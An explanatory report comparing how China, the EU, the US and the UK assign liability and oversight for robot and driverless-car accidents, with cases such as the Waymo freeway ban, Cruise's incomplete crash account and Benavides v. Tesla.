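Product liability is the main exception to the fault rule for robots. According to Zhao and Wang, the ninth point confirms that producers and sellers are liable when a defective AI product causes damage. Sun (2026), a law professor, explains in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules") that courts should judge the defect by the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own, and how much control the user had. These factors overlap with the EU's. In its own account of the drafting, *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) ("Technology is no exemption card"), the court presents different rules for different kinds of AI as a requirement of the Civil Code.

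The two rules explain an apparent disagreement among Chinese lawyers. 胡 quotes a lawyer, Luo Sikai, who thinks that liability for robot accidents depends on fault and that the brand owes nothing without evidence of a defect. Fault is the right test for the people who run a robot show. A victim suing the manufacturer doesn't need to show fault, but she does need to show a defect, which is likely to be difficult.

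#### Who holds the evidence

The companies hold the logs and technical data, as the law professor Zheng Fei points out in Zhao and Wang's article. A bystander can film an injury but has no access to the readings that explain it. Point 17 of the court's opinion helps somewhat by letting a party who can't collect evidence for objective reasons ask the court to collect it. The court may also act on its own initiative if necessary. For road accidents, the opinion goes further and lets courts require manufacturers, sellers and operators to supply true and complete driving records, as Liu (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* ("Passing the buck at the last second is history!"). The same rule would help a child hit by a restaurant robot.

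Luo also told Hu that robot accidents usually have no trusted third party like the traffic police, who investigate car accidents and issue a document that divides responsibility, so victims can only go to court. Zheng wants rules on keeping accident data, and suggests adjusting the burden of proof in highly technical cases where companies hold most of the evidence. Another law professor, Zhang Li, would require safety assessments and accident reports for humanoids in places such as schools and care homes.

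Since May 2026, a Hangzhou regulation has encouraged companies to give each robot a code that links to records of its production, sale, maintenance and disposal. The scheme is voluntary but resembles the register of robots that the British research councils' experts suggested in 2010. In Beijing's economic development zone, a pilot scheme requires safety staff and electronic fences at commercial robot shows.

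Insurance is still a weak substitute for clear rules. An insurance employee told 胡 that her company negotiates robot policies case by case because it has no agreed standard for deciding responsibility or loss. Insurers have almost no past claims to base prices on, and manufacturers may not want to share their data. The number of robots in public is growing quickly. Zhao and Pan cite business records showing about 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in April 2026, and operators need no licence.

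### Product liability in the United States

The United States has no federal product liability code. State courts developed most of the law, and in most states an injured person can sue over a manufacturing defect, a defective design or an inadequate warning. The first known death caused by a robot led to such a case. In 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed a worker, Robert Williams, and in 1983 a jury ordered the robot's maker to pay his family $10 million.

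A manufacturing defect means that one unit differs from its design, like a robot with a cracked wheel. Liability for this is strict, meaning that it doesn't depend on fault. Most failures of a learned program would raise a question of design instead, because every robot with the same software has the same flaw. Courts in many states then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury at an acceptable cost. When a neural network controls the robot, it is much easier to point to an extra proximity sensor or a lower speed than to say which of the network's millions of settings should have been different.

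American courts can sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect and other causes are unlikely. This resembles the EU's presumption for an obvious malfunction. But American law has no general counterpart to the EU's presumption for technically complex products, so a claimant who can't explain a robot's movement relies more heavily on expert witnesses.

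Discovery gives American claimants a great advantage. Before trial, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other, so a claimant doesn't need a new statute to ask for the robot's log, its source code or emails about earlier accidents. A court can also penalise a company that deliberately destroys relevant data. The woman a delivery robot knocked over in Arizona could use discovery to find out whether software or a remote operator was controlling it.

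| | EU, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the maker | Strict, if the product is defective | Strict, if the product is defective | Usually strict for manufacturing defects; design claims often need a better alternative |
| Claim against whoever used the robot | National law, usually fault | Fault, including a venue's duty to keep visitors safe | Mostly negligence |
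| Getting the log | Court order, once the claim is plausible | Request to the court to collect evidence | Discovery |
| Help when the cause is unclear | Four presumptions of defect | Few special rules for robots | Inference from the kind of accident |

The family in the Chaozhou restaurant accident could more easily sue the manufacturer under the new EU rules. They could argue that a food delivery robot that drives into a running child has obviously malfunctioned, because children can be expected to run in restaurants. In the United States, the family could demand the robot's data and ask about every similar collision, but the expert needed to interpret the answers would probably charge far more than the family could recover for a cut brow.

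## Who answers when a driverless car breaks the law or hurts someone?

When a lawsuit would cost more than the injured person could recover, accountability depends on police, regulators and insurers, who give driverless cars more attention than any other robot. The cars have to follow existing traffic laws, California requires companies to have a permit to operate them, and several countries require them to record data. They are therefore the best available test of robot accountability in practice.

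### A traffic stop with no driver

On 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a taxi that had made an illegal U-turn and found nobody at the wheel. The car belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The officers had no driver to ticket, so the department contacted the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025).

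Traffic law mostly treats a moving violation, such as running a red light, as the driver's offence. The driver pays the fine and can lose their licence for repeated offences. A parking ticket attaches to the vehicle, so it also works on a car with no driver. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, cites city data showing that Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totalling $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo was therefore fined for stopping in tour bus spaces but not for far more dangerous offences such as running a red light.

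California could have closed this gap by treating the company as the driver. Early drafts of a bill, AB 1777, would have had police cite the manufacturer for the violation, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). The version that became law in September 2024 replaced the citation with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance".

### What a notice triggers

Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026 under rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which gives driverless car companies their permits. An officer who stops a car leaves the notice with its registration papers or hands it to someone the company sends. The notice confirms that the car was driving itself and lists the alleged violation, time, place and number plate. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer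 thought the driving was dangerous.

A notice carries no fine, and the law sets no specific punishment for the violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) mentions only one penalty, which is that companies can lose their permits if they fail to pass a notice on. The DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) made this less clear by announcing that police could now "cite" companies.

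But a notice can force a company to explain itself. The DMV may ask for the car's speed, the braking and steering commands, and camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking. A human driver ticketed for running a red light doesn't have to supply anything like this. The evidence goes to the DMV, though, and the rules on notices don't provide a copy to a pedestrian who had to jump out of the way.

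Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which promoted the bill, expected the DMV to use the notices to track safety and adjust permits. This makes sense because all the cars in a fleet run the same program. Ten notices to one company for the same junction probably point to a fault that every car has, whereas tickets to ten human drivers there might mean very little.

After a traffic stop, the rules rely on the company to report its own alleged violation to the DMV. The officer has to send the DMV a copy of the notice only when there was no stop. If a company lost or ignored a notice, the DMV might never find out, so it would be safer for the police to send a copy every time. No court examines the allegation in the notice, so the DMV has to decide for itself how much weight ten such allegations deserve.

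### Penalties for blocking emergency crews

A driverless car can also do harm by standing still. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting in Austin, Texas. In California, Senator Dave Cortese's office cited about 1,500 stalled Waymos and delays of up to 53 minutes in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances*.

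Cortese's bill, SB 1246, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. A company will face a penalty of up to $10,000 if its car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A violation isn't a crime, but city and county lawyers can sue in civil court, and the city or county keeps the money.

CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists other duties in the law. Companies must have enough remote staff to handle the largest number of cars that could need help at once. Anyone who drives a car remotely must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. After a crash or a request from emergency services, companies must immediately send a local technician. They must also report response times every quarter, and the DMV will publish summaries.

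Thirty minutes is a very long time for someone having a heart attack. The $10,000 is a small sum for a company that plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000. Publishing response times may put more pressure on companies, because a city could see which one leaves its cars in the road longest.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

The DMV has a much stronger power than either law gives the police or the cities. It can restrict a company's permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did with Waymo in November 2026.

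On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. Within days, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Maxwell describes the Waymo coming dangerously close to a patrol car and signalling as if to overtake. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer then swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

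The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, and the public learned of the ban on 17 November. The order covers both the taxi service and driverless testing, as *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of trouble in construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "recurring incursions by [Waymo's] vehicles into active construction zones". The DMV therefore concluded that the earlier corrections hadn't worked.

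Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also went beyond the DMV's order by stopping driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its taxis kept running on city streets, and it continued to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

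To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It can also ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the ban stays in force meanwhile. This process puts the burden of explanation on the company that has the data and gives it a strong financial reason to find the fault. The public gets much less from it. In its statements, Waymo described the outcome of the Route 101 incident but did not explain why three cars made the same mistake.

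### What Waymo's crash figures show

Despite these events, Waymo has a good safety record by its own figures. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Potter adds that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

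How safe driverless cars look depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis, the company's researchers estimated the human crash rate from police records and mileage data for the cities where the taxis worked. They also adjusted for unreported injuries and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most. This is much fairer than a comparison with the whole country. However, the human average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, as well as people in old cars without automatic braking, so it is easier to beat than the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers in new cars.

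The figures are also of little use for comparing deaths, which are rare. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

The freeway incidents are consistent with the 82% figure. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash, though it could easily have killed a road worker. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles must come from city streets. The cars can be considerably safer than human drivers on those streets and still have a dangerous fault on freeways. A freeway-only ban fits this evidence well because it leaves the safer part of the service running. Taking all the taxis off the road might have pushed some passengers into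 cars with worse drivers.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The DMV can judge a hazard only if companies tell it the truth. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

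Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the playback. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meeting relied on the video and didn't mention the dragging themselves. The firm found no proof that they meant to deceive anyone and blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators.

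Several authorities punished the company:

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits | Unsafe cars, and misrepresenting their safety |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 penalty | Withholding the full story of the crash |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
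| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred | A false report to federal investigators |

All three financial penalties were for Cruise's account of the crash, not for the crash itself. They came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum compared with the billions that General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, recalled 950 cars to change the software, and lost its chief executive within a month. General Motors gave up on the taxi business in December 2024, but it cited costs and competition, so the crash wasn't the only reason.

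The public knows why the car moved again because Cruise also paid an engineering firm to examine the data and then published the findings. Cruise had good reason to do this because its permits were at stake. A company in less trouble might have fixed the software without publishing anything.

California's new rules make a repeat less likely. The DMV can now demand the sensor data and the braking and steering commands from the 30 seconds before a crash, so it relies less on a video shown at a meeting. It can also suspend a permit if an omission makes any submission misleading. But the dragging happened after the first impact, so a rule about the preceding 30 seconds wouldn't necessarily cover it. The DMV should require the recording to continue until the car stops for good.

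### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an injured man and a dead woman's family had to find the evidence themselves. The car had Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but needs a human driver to supervise it, so the car wasn't driverless.

George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet at about 60 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

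Tesla blamed McGee alone, because his foot on the accelerator had overridden the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others.

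#### The dispute over the data

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data, and the car's own copy was then marked for deletion. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the file, Tesla said it couldn't find one. In 2024 the plaintiffs' expert recovered data from the car's computer showing that Tesla's servers had received the file, and Tesla then located it. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy but hadn't deliberately concealed anything.

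Whichever is true, the recorder worked, as it had at Cruise. In both cases the company controlled the data, and outsiders got the full record only by insisting. Most injured people couldn't have paid for an expert to examine the car's computer or waited more than six years for a verdict.

#### The appeal

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said straight after the verdict that it would appeal. An appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, which can reduce the award or order another trial.

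The verdict applies most directly to cars that share the driving with a person. The jury rejected the idea that a careless driver bears all the blame. In a case involving a driverless car, a jury would have no driver to assign 67% of the blame to.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars under Standing General Order 2021-01, which it relaxed in June 2025. A company must report a serious crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company now has five days to do so, whereas the earlier version required a first report within a day. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars, less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely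 to exceed $1,000. The rules are looser for driver assistance systems such as Autopilot.

NHTSA has enforced this order at least once, when it penalised Cruise. The order also gives researchers a national list of crashes, which doesn't exist for any other kind of robot. But the list doesn't include near misses or the miles each company drove, and without the mileage it can't show whose cars crash more often. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep its description of a crash confidential, and Tesla has regularly done so.

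California's rules fill some of these gaps. Companies must send the DMV their full federal crash reports, and keep doing so even if NHTSA withdraws its order. Every quarter, they must also report the miles their cars drove, certain system failures, and each time a car got stuck.

### Duties to store driving data

A crash report is a company's summary, so investigators also need the original data. The rules on storing it differ a good deal:

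| Rules | What the car or company must store | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| California | At least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, kept for three years | The DMV can demand it |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The times when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, made an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision | Depends on national law |
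| Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving | Position, speed, software status, commands from outside and other data, including for near misses | The federal motor authority, and people who need it for an injury claim |
| China's standard GB 44497-2024 | Data on the vehicle, its driving system and its surroundings | Courts can make companies supply complete driving records |

The UN rule mostly settles whether the person or the system was driving, which matters a great deal for a car like McGee's but hardly at all for an empty taxi. The Chinese standard, compulsory for new types of car since January 2026, covers much more of what the car detected. It would help with disputes in which a system hands control back just before a crash and the company then blames the driver.

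Germany's rule is the most useful for finding faults early. California's 30-second duty applies only to collisions, so it didn't require Waymo to preserve data from the three cars that drove into the closure on Route 101. The DMV can still ask for whatever Waymo kept. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper must also store data about near misses, malfunctions and unplanned swerves. German claimants can request the data they need for their cases, while the Benavides family had to fight Tesla for theirs.

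### The UK names a responsible company

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company has to accept responsibility for how a car drives before the car may drive itself on the road. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. A taxi service with nobody in charge inside the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. A person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but she must take over when the car properly prompts her to.

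The Act also defines a "traffic infraction", which a driverless car commits if it does something that would be an offence if a person were driving. The regulator can then fine the responsible company, order it to correct the problem or compensate people, or suspend its authorisation. California's police notice serves part of the same purpose but does not carry a fine.

Two other parts of the Act address the failures at Cruise. One makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, and individual managers can be guilty as well as the company. The penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The other creates inspectors for the kind of no-blame investigation that Winfield and colleagues want for robots, with powers to enter premises and demand evidence.

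The government has to set safety principles that require the cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, and harder to measure because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers.

The government planned to bring the Act's full system into force in the second half of 2027, so its inspectors have no track record yet. The Act also leaves important details, including much of what companies must record and share, to later regulations.

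### Causes, compensation and changed behaviour

In principle, the British arrangement seems best for finding causes. Its inspectors don't depend on a company's goodwill or on a victim who can afford experts, and they can publish lessons for the whole industry. The nearest American equivalent, the National Transportation Safety Board, explained Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in great detail, but it investigates only a small number of road crashes. NHTSA's reports show that crashes happened, but much less often show why. A lawsuit can uncover the cause, as the Benavides case did, but that took six years and very determined lawyers.

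Compensation works best when the injured person doesn't have to prove anything about the software. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault, and insurance normally covers the damages. Neither system is likely to produce an award of $243 million, but someone with a broken leg is much better off with a prompt insurance payment than with a small chance of a huge verdict, even if nobody then investigates what caused the accident.

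Threatening a company's permit changes its behaviour fastest. Waymo stopped driving on California freeways as soon as the state ordered it to, then voluntarily stopped using freeways elsewhere. Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing after the DMV threatened to suspend its licences there. Small fines seem to have much less effect. Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, and its 2026 total had almost reached that figure by July. Its fleet was growing, so each car may not have parked illegally more often, but the fines clearly didn't stop the violations.

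A weakness of permits is that a ban becomes harder to impose as more people rely on the service. Closing a taxi company with 20,000 cars could leave people stranded in a dozen cities, far more disruption than the inconvenience to a few passengers from closing one with 200. Regulators of large services therefore need restrictions that apply only to one type of road, one neighbourhood or one version of the software.
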